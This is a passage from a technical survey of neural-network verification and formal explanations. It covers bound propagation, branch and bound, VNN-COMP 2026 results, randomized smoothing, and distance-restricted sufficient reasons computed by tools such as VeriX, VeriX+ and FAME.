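The program has some freedom in choosing the lines. For an upper bound on an unstable ReLU, the natural choice is the line that joins the ends. For a lower bound, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid, and the best slope depends on the rest of the network. For example, the true minimum of ReLU(z) − z/2 for z between −2 and 2 is 0. Slopes of 0 and 1 both give a lower bound of −1, while a slope of ½ gives 0. With thousands of neurons, nobody can pick the slopes by hand, so the improved version, α-CROWN,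 adjusts them by gradient ascent, the same kind of optimisation that trains networks.

### Branch and bound

Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ was easy because only one neuron was unstable. Branch and bound extends the idea to networks with many unstable neurons:

1. Run a quick attack. If it finds an adversarial example, the decision is not robust and the search ends.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the region. If it is positive, the proof is finished.
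3. Otherwise pick an unstable neuron and make two cases, one where it is active and one where it is inactive.
4. Bound the margin in each case, discard the cases with a positive bound, and split the others again.

For a ReLU network, the method is complete, meaning that it always reaches an answer given enough time. Once every neuron has a fixed sign, the network is linear within each case, and a linear program can find the exact minimum. But n unstable neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 neurons. The choice of neuron in step 3 matters a great deal, because it can determine whether a split settles both cases at once or just doubles the work.

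A program can also split the ranges of the inputs. In the example, interval bounds alone prove robustness if we cut the region into 25 squares with sides of 0.4. With d inputs, the same cut would make 5ᵈ boxes, which is too many for even a small colour photograph, with its thousands of inputs. Verifiers tend to split inputs when there are only a few of them, and otherwise split neurons.

Choosing splits more cleverly is unlikely to avoid exponential running time in general, because networks can encode logical formulas. The same obstacle makes robustness by feature count hard to compute. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the organisers Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a set of 100 test queries that encode random formulas, with up to 100 variables each, as ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The exponential running time applies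 to the worst case, and four of the tools in 2026 solved all of these queries.

Much of the recent progress comes from making better use of each case. The most successful verifier, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds for many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. It also tightens each case's bound using the condition that defines the case (such as x₁ ≥ x₂), and it uses the results of finished cases to rule out combinations of active and inactive neurons in other cases.

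Its main addition in 2025 was a technique called Clip-and-Verify. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe it as removing the parts of a case that are already proved and tightening the bounds on the neurons in what remains. The two-neuron network shows why this helps. The linear relaxation gave m(x) ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5, which is positive wherever x₁ + 3x₂ is above 1. Only a small corner near (0, 0) is left, where x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ at most 1/3. In that corner x₁ − x₂ lies between −1/3 and 1, so a tighter line fits over the ReLU:

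ReLU(z) ≤ 0.75z + 0.25, and therefore m(x) ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 0.25 ≥ 0.25.

The proof needs no splits. On harder problems, clipping makes the search smaller. The α,β-CROWN team reports that clipping cut problem size and running time by more than half for queries about the stability of neural controllers.

### Proofs for changes to a few pixels

A limit on the number of changed features needs extra work, because the inputs that differ from an image in at most three pixels don't form one box. There are 2,763,520 ways to choose three pixels out of 256, and each choice has a box of its own. A verifier can settle many of them together. If it frees ten pixels at once and the proof succeeds, the proof covers all 120 triples among those ten. (It also shows that the other 246 pixels are a sufficient set.)

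The queries that remain are similar to each other, so the verifier can try to reuse parts of old proofs. After proving one query, it can store the intervals at some middle layer as a template, widened as far as the proof allows. If a later query's intervals fit inside the template, the verifier doesn't need to check the remaining layers. Das and colleagues built FastCert, a tool that decides whether to use templates and at which layers to store them. On average, it was only 1.13 times as fast as the previous way of using templates. They again attribute the limited gain to unstable neurons. A template wide enough to contain many queries has to treat a neuron as unstable if it is unstable in any of them, and with too many unstable neurons the proof fails.

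### What verifiers could handle in 2026

VNN-COMP is the best available evidence of what these programs can do, because the organisers run every tool themselves on cloud machines of equal cost. A query consists of a network, a region, a requirement on the output and a time limit. Thirteen tools entered in 2026, and the main track had 3,373 queries in 24 sets. Many queries are about robustness, but some are about other properties, such as whether a collision-avoidance network ever outputs certain bad advice.

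α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025. It decided 3,164 queries correctly, 1,982 by proving the requirement and 1,182 by finding a counterexample. The organisers judged one answer incorrect, which leaves 208 queries undecided, or 6.2 percent. That figure flatters the state of the art a little. Almost a third of the queries concern tiny networks for classifying sentences, and α,β-CROWN decided every one. Without them, the undecided share is 9.1 percent.

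The results for individual sets of robustness queries vary far more:

| Classifier | Parameters, largest network | Time limit per query | Proved robust | Adversarial example found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
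| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 1.8 million | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | 76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |

A network's size is clearly not the main obstacle to a proof. The largest network in the competition, VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters and had no undecided queries, while transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters had 77 undecided queries out of 200. This is partly because some of the VGGNet-16 queries allow only a single pixel to change, which makes few neurons unstable. Transformers also contain products and exponentials, and splitting the range of these curved functions makes each piece closer to linear but never exactly linear.

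The undecided shares do not carry over to ordinary images, because the people who proposed the queries chose hard ones. For the two sets of small photographs with 100 and 200 classes, and for the transformers, they left out images that plain CROWN could certify. A fairer estimate comes from another set in the competition, whose designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries, or 5 percent. The share ranged from 1.3 percent to 14.3 percent across the networks, all of which were trained to be easy to certify.

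The programs have become much faster on older problems. The collision-avoidance queries date from 2017, when verifying one took from seconds to days and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 of them within a limit of 116 seconds per query.

One entry, SuperSimple, gives some idea of how much branch and bound contributes. It deliberately left out branch and bound and used only an attack followed by CROWN and α-CROWN. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs against the winner's 1,982. The comparison is somewhat unfair to simple methods because several query sets exclude queries that plain CROWN can prove. Still, finding adversarial examples seems to require much simpler methods than proving that none exist.

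A team at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Vibecheck decided 3,108 queries, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and the organisers found no incorrect answers. Writing a competitive verifier used to take a research group years, so coding agents may speed up the field more than any single new bound.

One weakness of the competition is that a tool can claim robustness without supplying evidence, and its answer counts as correct unless another tool refutes it. By contrast, when tools disagree, a tool that claims a violation must supply the counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. ACT, another entry, declared all 200 transformer queries robust, while α,β-CROWN verified 123. That could be a real advance, but I would not rely on it yet, because the set excludes images for which an attack found an adversarial example,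 so a program that always answered "robust" would probably have done as well. The organisers also judged ten of ACT's answers on other sets incorrect.

In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues counted 55 incorrect answers from SobolBox, an openly unsound tool that infers robustness from sampled inputs. The count rose to 437 when the organisers also accepted counterexamples that missed the requirement by up to a millionth, to allow for rounding. The organisers would like every claim of robustness to eventually come with a proof that a separate program can check.

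### Randomized smoothing

Bounding methods need access to every layer of a network, and they work less well as networks grow. Randomized smoothing can start from any classifier, called the base classifier, and only needs to run it, because the method certifies a second, smoothed classifier built from the base one. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier is most likely to give the input after normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is added to every feature. To estimate that class, the method runs the base classifier on many noisy copies of the input.

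Suppose the base classifier gives a noisy copy the top class with probability at least p_A, and any other class with probability at most p_B, where p_A is the larger. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that the smoothed classifier's decision then stays the same for every change with an l2 distance below

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the inverse values are about 2.33 and −2.33, so the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

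The proof depends on how much two clouds of noisy copies overlap. Moving the input by a distance d moves its whole cloud by d. If d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly cover the same inputs, so the base classifier must return each class with similar probability on both. The probability of the top class falls most when the base classifier has a straight boundary at right angles to the move. With two classes, it then falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). In the numerical example, it falls from 0.99 to 0.91 at a distance of 0.5, and to 0.5 at 1.16, where the decision may flip.

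A linear classifier attains this worst case, so the radius is exact. For the linear classifier with weights (3, 4), the l2 distance from the input (3, 4) to the decision boundary is 4. With σ = 2, the boundary is two standard deviations away, so p_A is Φ(2) and the formula gives the same distance, 2 × 2 = 4.

The exact value of p_A is unknown for a neural network, so a program estimates it from samples and uses a cautious lower limit. The resulting certificate can therefore be false. At 99.9 percent confidence, the chance of a false certificate for a given input is at most 1 in 1,000. Over 10,000 inputs, we should expect at most ten false certificates, without knowing which ones they are.

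The sample size also caps the radius. Even if every noisy copy gets the same class, a finite sample cannot show that p_A is 1. With two classes, σ = 0.5 and 99.9 percent confidence, the largest radius that the program can certify is:

| Noisy copies | Largest radius |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |

A hundred times as much computation increases the radius by about 55 percent. Increasing σ raises the cap in proportion, but too much noise destroys information the classifier needs. The earlier classifier calls a reading "normal" between 0 and 2.82. For the reading 1.41, in the middle of that range, the certified radius with exact probabilities is 1.35 for σ = 0.5, 1.21 for σ = 1 and 0.75 for σ = 2. For σ = 4, "low" and "high" are each more likely than "normal", so the smoothed classifier gets the reading wrong. For this reason, developers usually train the base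 classifier on noisy inputs.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base classifier may well change its answer after a tiny change to the same input, so someone who certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys the base classifier to save time has no guarantee. Deploying the smoothed classifier requires running the network many times for each decision, with a small chance that the sample gives the wrong class or no clear winner.

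When an image has many features, an l2 radius allows only faint changes to the whole image. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 features, a radius of 1.16 allows a uniform change of about 0.021 per feature, or about 5 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. For an image with 150,528 features, the same radius allows a uniform change of less than one step.

Izza and Marques-Silva object that methods based on sampling the feature space offer only probabilistic guarantees. For smoothing, the chance of error comes from the random noise used to estimate p_A. If that estimate is right, the certificate covers every input within the radius, including any that an attacker chooses.

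Their objection applies more strongly to a newer method, conformal prediction, which the tool NNV used in 2025 and its successor n2v brought to the 2026 competition. The method samples inputs from the region, records how the network's outputs vary, and derives bounds that should hold for another random input with a chosen probability. It applies to the original network and, as Ladner and colleagues note, works better on large networks and inputs than exact methods do. But an adversarial example that occupies one billionth of the region would almost never appear in the sample, and its existence would not violate the guarantee.

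## Sufficient reasons that hold within a bounded distance

A verifier can prove that a decision is not ε-robust by producing an adversarial example, but that example may differ from the instance in every pixel, so it gives little idea of which pixels matter. A sufficient reason identifies specific features, but for neural networks it often includes nearly all of them, because the decision must hold for every value in the free features' domains.

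A simple classifier with 100 pixels shows how this happens. Each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 1, and the classifier returns "yes" if the brightnesses add up to at least 45. In the instance, every pixel is at 0.5, so the total is 50. A free pixel can fall to 0, which lowers the total by 0.5. Ten free pixels can bring it down to exactly 45, and an eleventh would reverse the decision, so every sufficient reason has 90 pixels. Networks that spread their evidence thinly over an image have the same problem. (Not all do, as Darwiche's three white pixels show.)

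Limiting the size of each change shortens the reason. If each pixel may change by at most 0.2, a sufficient reason needs 75 pixels. With a limit of 0.1 it needs 50, and with a limit of 0.05 it needs none, because even 100 such changes lower the total by only 5.

### The definition and an example

Huang and Marques-Silva, in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, build this limit into the definition. A set X is sufficient within distance ε of an instance v if

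for every x in F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X and d(v, x) ≤ ε, then κ(x) = κ(v).

A distance-restricted sufficient reason is a set of features that meets this condition but would fail it if we dropped any feature. A distance-restricted necessary reason is a minimal set of features that we can change to reverse the decision without moving the input further than ε.

If X is empty, the condition is ε-robustness. If d counts the features that change and ε equals the total number of features, the limit excludes nothing and X is an ordinary sufficient set. Papers on neural networks often omit the word "restricted", so readers have to check whether the definition includes an ε. Boumazouza and colleagues, for example, use "abductive explanation" for the restricted notion.

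Huang and Marques-Silva's example has three real-valued features. The classifier returns class 1 if x₁ lies strictly between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃, and class 0 otherwise. The instance (1, 1, 1) gets class 1. With no limit on distance, changing any one feature on its own can reverse the decision, since x₁ can be changed to 2, and x₂ or x₃ to 4. The only sufficient reason therefore consists of all three features.

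If only inputs within l1 distance 1 are allowed, fixing x₁ at 1 is enough, because x₂ + x₃ can rise from 2 to at most 3, which is still below 4. Fixing nothing is not enough, because moving x₁ to 0 or 2 reverses the decision. Within this distance, {1} is therefore both the only sufficient reason and the only necessary reason.

The sufficient reason changes with ε. The decision reverses as soon as x₁ falls below 0.5, so it is robust up to ε = 0.5, and the only sufficient reason is the empty set. For ε above 0.5 and up to 2, the reason is {1}. Beyond 2, either x₂ or x₃ alone can push the sum above 4, so the reason again contains all three features.

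### How the reasons change with the distance

Under l-infinity distance, where all three features can move by ε at once, the same instance goes through more stages. Each row of this table includes its upper limit:

| ε | Sufficient reasons | Necessary reasons |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1/3 | the empty set | none |
| 1/3 to 0.4 | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1, 2, 3} |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | {1}, {2, 3} | {1, 2}, {1, 3} |
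| 0.5 to 1 | {1} | {1} |
| 1 to 2 | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | {1}, {2, 3} |
| above 2 | {1, 2, 3} | {1}, {2}, {3} |

At ε = 0.45, for example, fixing x₂ and x₃ is enough because their sum is 2 and 4x₁ can't fall below 2.2. The bottom row gives the answer with no bound on the distance.

The duality between sufficient and necessary reasons holds in every row, and Huang and Marques-Silva prove that it holds for any choice of distance and ε. Every sufficient reason must therefore fix at least one of the features that an adversarial example within ε changes.

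The top row is the awkward case. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) states that if no adversarial example lies within ε, there is no necessary reason and the only sufficient reason is the empty set. (Their earlier paper on the pros and cons of robustness also gave the empty set as the necessary reason, which can't be right because it would mean that changing nothing reverses the decision.) Someone who asks why a network read a very clear 7 as a 7 may therefore get an empty list. A distance-restricted sufficient reason describes what we would have to hold fixed to make the decision robust at ε, which doesn't really explain why the classifier chose a class. If the decision is already robust, we don't have to hold anything fixed.

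A sufficient reason can still contain a feature however small ε is. For example, it is {1} at the point where Izza and Marques-Silva's one-feature classifier switches class.

A set of features that can reverse the decision within distance ε can also reverse it within any larger distance, but it may no longer be minimal. Huang and Marques-Silva show this for the instance (1, 1), with two features that range from 0 to 1. They list only four values of the classifier, and one rule that fits them is to return class 1 exactly when x₁ + x₂ is above 1. Within l-infinity distance 0.5, reversing the decision requires moving both features to 0.5, so the necessary reason is {1, 2}. Within distance 1, moving either feature to 0 reverses the decision, so {1, 2} is no longer minimal and the necessary reasons are {1} and {2}.

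By duality, the sufficient reasons change from {1} and {2} to the single set {1, 2}. This contradicts a remark in the same paper that the number of sufficient reasons never falls as ε grows. However, a set proved sufficient at one distance stays sufficient at every smaller one, though it may then contain unnecessary features.

### Is the choice of ε arbitrary?

Huang and Marques-Silva leave ε to the user, who should choose it according to how much the explanation has to cover or how much robustness the instance needs. In practice, researchers often borrow a value. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also has to choose ε when searching for circuits, parts of a network that reproduce the behaviour of the whole. The circuits are trivial if ε is too small, while a value that is too large allows unrealistic inputs. The paper uses values common in earlier verification work or picks ones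 that balance circuit size against robustness. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but an explanation may then have 50 pixels instead of 75 only because of the choice of ε, as happened with the 100-pixel classifier.

The guarantee is also local, so two instances that share a restricted sufficient reason can get different decisions, which is impossible with an unrestricted one. For example, (1, 5, 5) agrees with (1, 1, 1) on x₁ but gets class 0.

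Features with only two values cause a worse problem. If a dataset records sex as 0 or 1, no input within l-infinity distance 0.1 of an applicant has a different sex. Sex would never appear in a restricted reason, even if the classifier decided by sex alone, and anyone who used these reasons to test for discrimination would wrongly conclude that there was none.

The main argument for the restriction is that it makes the computation feasible. Huang and Marques-Silva report that methods for unrestricted reasons could handle networks with a few tens of ReLU neurons. With ε at 0.05 and 0.1, they computed restricted reasons for collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU neurons, although these networks have only five input features. Their method works with any verifier that can hold chosen features fixed, so faster verifiers also mean faster explanations. According to *Faster Verified Explanations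 for Neural Networks* (2025), finding an optimal restricted reason is still limited to networks with 20 to 60 ReLU neurons, and the reasons found for larger networks may be longer than necessary.

For images, it is worth accepting reasons that hold only within a distance ε. The camera's noise or an attacker's limits can guide the choice of ε, and for most image networks, proving a reason without such a bound is impractical. Reporting the reasons at several values of ε also helps, since the value at which they stop being empty is the robustness of the decision. For loan applications and similar data, where whole categories can change, reasons that hold at any distance are safer whenever the classifier is small enough to compute them.

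### "Even if" explanations against one named class

Both notions treat all other classes alike, but some mistakes are worse than others. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, describe a network that classifies traffic signs. For one stop sign, the nearest wrong class is "no passing", while the dangerous one is "60 km/h". Their tool, ViTaX, lets the user choose which class to guard against.

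ViTaX ranks the features by how strongly the named class's score responds to each of them. It then looks for the longest list from the top of the ranking that passes this test: when the listed features change by up to ε and all others stay fixed,

lowest score of the present class > highest score of the named class.

The result is an "even if" explanation, or semifactual: even if these features change by ε, the classifier does not score "60 km/h" above "stop".

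The listed features are the ones left free to vary. If the proof covered every other class, the unlisted features would form a sufficient set within distance ε, though not necessarily a minimal one. But the proof covers only the named class, so a third class can still score highest. Suppose the present class always scores at least 4 and the named class at most 3, but a third class can reach 5. The test succeeds, but the decision may change. Wang and colleagues report a similar case for a "50" sign, in which the named class was "end of 80 limit" and the solver could not rule out "60".

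An optional condition in their method would close this gap. It requires the named class's highest score to exceed the highest score of every remaining class, which puts all the remaining classes below the present class. They left this condition out of their evaluation because it is hard to meet when several classes have similar scores.

The other gap is that the proof assumes the unlisted features keep their exact values, so it doesn't cover camera noise. A decision can pass the test and still switch to the named class after a change of ε to the whole image.

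Wang and colleagues tested ViTaX on 100 correctly classified images, using a small network for handwritten digits and another for traffic signs. They compared it with VeriX, which computes distance-restricted sufficient reasons, and with versions of LIME and Anchors adapted to find features that preserve the decision with high probability. Their "fidelity" measures how much the worst change to the listed features raises the named class's score relative to the present class's, with a penalty if other classes overtake the named one. In a second test, they kept the listed features fixed, replaced the rest with values from images of the named class, and counted how often over 500 trials the decision did not flip to that class.

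| Method | Fidelity (digits / signs) | Did not flip to named class (digits / signs) | Features listed (digits / signs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViTaX | 0.56 / 0.78 | 97% / 70% | 121 / 31 |
| VeriX | 0.16 / 0.10 | 99% / 93% | 472 / 765 |
| Anchors, adapted | 0.11 / 0.57 | 94% / 56% | 42 / 75 |
| LIME, adapted | 0.09 / 0.32 | 93% / 60% | 44 / 47 |

ViTaX has the highest fidelity on both datasets, and it was much faster than VeriX (12 seconds per digit against 700). But fidelity favors ViTaX because it measures how the score of the class the user named responds to the chosen features, and ViTaX chooses features by that same response. VeriX does not use the named class. The second test is a fairer check of whether the listed features keep the decision from changing, and VeriX does better on it, especially on signs.

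In the last column, a shorter list means a weaker guarantee for ViTaX, because its list contains the features that may change. Wang and colleagues nevertheless count a shorter list as better, arguing that it isolates the weak spot. This makes sense for VeriX, whose list contains the features that must stay fixed. On the digits, which have 784 pixels, ViTaX lets 121 change on average. VeriX fixes 472 and lets the remaining 312 change, and its guarantee covers all the other classes. In a comparison of solvers on a smaller network, ViTaX let 130 pixels change with an exact solver and only 111 with an approximate one, so the approximate solver's list counts as the better explanation even though that solver could prove less.

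The length of the list is more informative for comparing classes. For images of a 4, ViTaX could free an average of 9.6 percent of the pixels when the named class was 9, and between 14.9 and 17.7 percent when it was any other digit. The lower figure for 9 is consistent with how similar a 4 and a 9 look.

Wang and colleagues also ran ViTaX on five more complex digit networks, the largest with about 694,000 parameters, using ten images for each. When they raised ε from about 0.10 to 0.22, the average list for one of these networks shrank from 476 pixels to 238, so more pixels had to stay fixed, as expected. For these networks they used a solver based on the method in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025), which relies on conformal prediction. The results are therefore not proofs, and a rare input could still let the named class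 win.

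## Computing sufficient reasons for neural networks

A verifier can check whether one chosen set of features is sufficient within distance ε, but an image of 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ sets to choose from. The usual way to search them is the deletion algorithm, which needs only one query to the verifier per feature:

1. Fix every feature.
2. Free the next feature and ask the verifier whether any change to the free features, within ε, reverses the decision.
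3. If no change does, leave the feature free. If one does, fix the feature again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every feature has had its turn. The features still fixed are the answer.

The example is again Huang and Marques-Silva's classifier, which returns class 1 if x₁ lies strictly between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃. The instance is (1, 1, 1), and each feature may change by up to 0.45.

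| Feature to free | Worst input within ε | 4x₁ | x₂ + x₃ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (0.55, 1, 1) | 2.2 | 2 | leave x₁ free |
| x₂ | (0.55, 1.45, 1) | 2.2 | 2.45 | fix x₂ again |
| x₃ | (0.55, 1, 1.45) | 2.2 | 2.45 | fix x₃ again |

The answer is {2, 3}.

### Why one pass is enough

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) prove in *VERIX* that this procedure returns a sufficient set if the verifier is sound, and a minimal one if the verifier is also complete. The set is sufficient because the algorithm leaves a feature free only after the verifier has proved that the decision stays the same under any change to all the free features at once. The last such proof covers exactly the features that are free at the end.

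The counterexamples show that the final answer is minimal. When the algorithm fixed x₂ again, it had found the input (0.55, 1.45, 1), which gets class 0. Later steps can free more features, but those already freed stay free, so dropping x₂ from the final answer would still allow this input. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* uses the same property, called monotonicity, to show that no feature needs to be checked twice.

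An incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown". The algorithm then has to fix the feature without a counterexample, so the explanation is still sufficient but may contain unnecessary features. Wu and colleagues measured this effect with their tool, VeriX. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.05, explanations averaged 181 pixels with a complete verifier and 331 with an incomplete one, while the average time fell from 175 to 106 seconds. On traffic signs with ε = 0.005, the incomplete verifier gave 385 pixels instead of 357 and saved no time. Even the complete verifier could fail to answer, because VeriX stopped each query after 300 seconds.

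### The order of the features

If we run the example in the opposite order, x₃ and x₂ both stay free, because 4x₁ is 4 and x₂ + x₃ can reach only 2.9. x₁ cannot also be freed, so the answer is {1}. Both {1} and {2, 3} are minimal, but {2, 3} is twice as large.

Freeing the least influential features first usually gives smaller explanations. In the example these are x₂ and x₃, since x₁ counts four times as much. VeriX estimates influence by setting each pixel to zero, or inverting its brightness, and recording how much the network's confidence drops. On the digits, this order gave explanations of 181 pixels, compared with 294 for a random order.

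Setting a pixel to zero is a crude test when the explanation allows changes of only a few percent. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the successor, VeriX+, which changes one pixel at a time by up to ε and computes a lower bound on the score of the predicted class. VeriX+ frees the pixels with the highest bounds first. For a convolutional network that reads traffic signs, the new order shortened the average explanation from 569 pixels to 356, but it made little difference on digits. Wu and colleagues suspect that the digit explanations were already close to the smallest possible, but they didn't compute the smallest ones.

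Finding a smallest sufficient reason for a neural network's decision is too hard to do routinely. It involves asking whether there is a set of at most k features such that, with those features fixed, every allowed input keeps the decision. Questions with this "there is, such that for every" form make up the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ. For neural networks the question is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, meaning at least as hard as any other in the class, a result that *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) credits to Barceló and colleagues. Under standard assumptions, an algorithm would need more than a polynomial number of verifier queries in the worst case, even if the verifier answered each one instantly. Finding a minimal reason, from which no feature can be removed, takes at most 784 queries for a 784-pixel image.

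### Freeing many features at once

Running hundreds of queries in sequence is slow, but testing every feature separately in parallel and freeing all those that pass is unsound, because features that are safe to free individually may not be safe to free together. Take a classifier that returns "yes" if at least one of two features is 1, and the instance (1, 1). Freeing either feature alone can't change the decision, because the other is still 1. But freeing both allows the input (0, 0), for which the classifier returns "no".

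However, fixing features in parallel is safe. If changing a feature together with those already free reverses the decision, that feature must stay fixed whatever we do with the rest.

VeriX+ tries to free features in batches, starting with the first half in a single query. If the proof succeeds, the whole half stays free, and if it fails, VeriX+ splits the half and tries again. This method handles the "or" classifier correctly, because the query that frees both features finds the counterexample (0, 0). It gives the same answer as the one-by-one algorithm run in the same order. It needs far fewer queries than that algorithm when almost every feature can be free, but more when almost none can. On the convolutional digit network, it cut the average time from 399 seconds to 46.

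The batches still have to follow an order chosen in advance. Boumazouza and colleagues object that choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is meant to show. Their tool, FAME, instead uses the verifier's linear bounds to choose the batch.

The network with two hidden neurons from the section on verification shows how. Its decision at (1, 1) is class A, both features may change by up to 1, and the linear relaxation gave

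m(x) ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5,

where m is the margin of class A. At the instance the right side equals 1.5, and we can treat this as a budget. Each feature has a cost, which is the most that it can lower the bound by moving within ε. Since the bound is linear, the costs simply add up:

| Free features | Cost | Bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| x₂ | 1.5 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 2.0 | −0.5 |

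FAME calls this calculation a batch certificate. Adding the features' separate contributions is sound, unlike combining separate yes-or-no answers, because the bound holds over the whole region, including inputs where every feature changes at once.

FAME frees x₁, the feature with the smaller effect on its bounds, and then can't certify freeing x₂ too, so it returns {x₂}. But splitting proved that this decision is robust at ε = 1, so the true sufficient reason is the empty set. FAME's answer is minimal only in the sense that its bounds can't certify freeing another feature. Boumazouza and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a final run of VeriX+ with an exact verifier, which would free x₂ as well.

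With more than two classes, each rival class has its own bound and budget, and a batch must stay within every budget. Finding the largest batch is then a knapsack problem with several limits, which is NP-hard. FAME instead looks at the largest share of any budget that each feature would use, and repeatedly picks the feature for which this share is smallest. Suppose the budgets are 10 and 20, and three features use (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3). Their largest shares are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, so FAME frees the third feature, then the first. The second no longer fits, because it would bring the total for the first rival to 12. In a single round of tests, this method came within nine features of the exact solution on average and was about ten times as fast.

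The budgets improve when fewer inputs are possible. If only one feature of the small network may change at a time, x₁ − x₂ stays between −1 and 1 instead of −2 and 2. A tighter line then bounds the ReLU from above, and the network's bound becomes 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂, which raises the budget from 1.5 to 2. FAME therefore limits how many features may change, frees a batch no larger than that limit, and recomputes the bounds with that batch free and a limited number of other features allowed to change. It repeats this until no batch fits, then tests the remaining features one by one.

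### Sizes and running times

The table compares the tools on four networks, two for digits and two for traffic signs. The VeriX column and the first VeriX+ column come from the VeriX+ paper. The last two columns come from the FAME paper, which reports results for the same networks on a different computer. Each entry gives the average number of features in the explanation and the average time. All the averages exclude images whose decision is ε-robust, since their explanation is empty.

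| Network | ε | VeriX | VeriX+ | VeriX+, rerun for FAME | FAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 0.05 | 187 in 92 s | 180 in 28 s | 280 in 14 s | 225 in 8.8 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 0.05 | 106 in 439 s | 101 in 42 s | 160 in 57 s | 122 in 5.6 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 0.01 | 529 in 615 s | 334 in 150 s | 313 in 56 s | 333 in 5.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 0.01 | 569 in 1,898 s | 356 in 251 s | 338 in 185 s | 322 in 7.4 s |

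FAME is clearly faster than VeriX+. On the convolutional sign network, it took 7.4 seconds compared with 185, and its explanations were slightly shorter. A final run of VeriX+ on FAME's explanations for that network found no more features to free, so they were already minimal.

The claim that FAME also produces shorter explanations is weaker. Boumazouza and colleagues report "consistent gains" in both size and time, but on the fully connected sign network their explanations were longer than those of VeriX+, 333 features against 313. On the digits, their explanations were shorter than those from their own rerun of VeriX+, but longer than the ones Wu and colleagues published for the same networks and the same ε. This casts doubt on FAME's advantage on digits, though it doesn't prove that VeriX+ gives shorter explanations, because the two papers may have used different images or settings.

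All four networks are tiny, with at most about 31,000 parameters. The largest network in these papers is ResNet-2B, which classifies small colour photographs and has a little over 100,000 parameters and about 6,000 ReLU neurons. Boumazouza and colleagues ran FAME on 100 images with ε = 2/255, treating each of the 1,024 pixels as one feature. The exact pipeline of VeriX+ ran out of time or memory. FAME freed an average of 5.5 pixels in a single round. When it kept tightening the bounds, it freed an average of 476, but this took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor. Boumazouza and colleagues know of no earlier formal explanations for such a complex architecture.

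The average number of free pixels was lower after the full procedure, at 241, which leaves 783 of the 1,024 fixed. This is odd, because the last stage can only free more pixels. The fully connected sign network shows a similar oddity, with an average of 243 features after one round and 333 after all rounds. The averages may cover different sets of images, but the paper doesn't explain either case.

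In either case, computing explanations scales only to much smaller networks than verification does, which can handle some queries about networks with millions of parameters. One reason is that an explanation requires many queries. Another is that the deletion algorithm leads to hard ones. A robustness query is often easy because the margin is large, but the deletion algorithm keeps freeing features until freeing one more would let the decision change, and near that point even slightly loose bounds fail to prove that the decision holds.

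### Faster queries without a distance limit

Two papers from 2026 speed up the computation of explanations that hold no matter how far the free features move. Both start from the 2019 method of Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, which runs the deletion algorithm with a mixed-integer solver. The method encodes the network as linear constraints plus one binary variable per ReLU neuron, indicating whether the neuron is active, and these variables account for most of the computation.

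In *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) compute interval bounds before each query. If the bounds prove that the feature can be free, they skip the solver. If not, they use the bounds to remove the variable of every neuron that can no longer switch.

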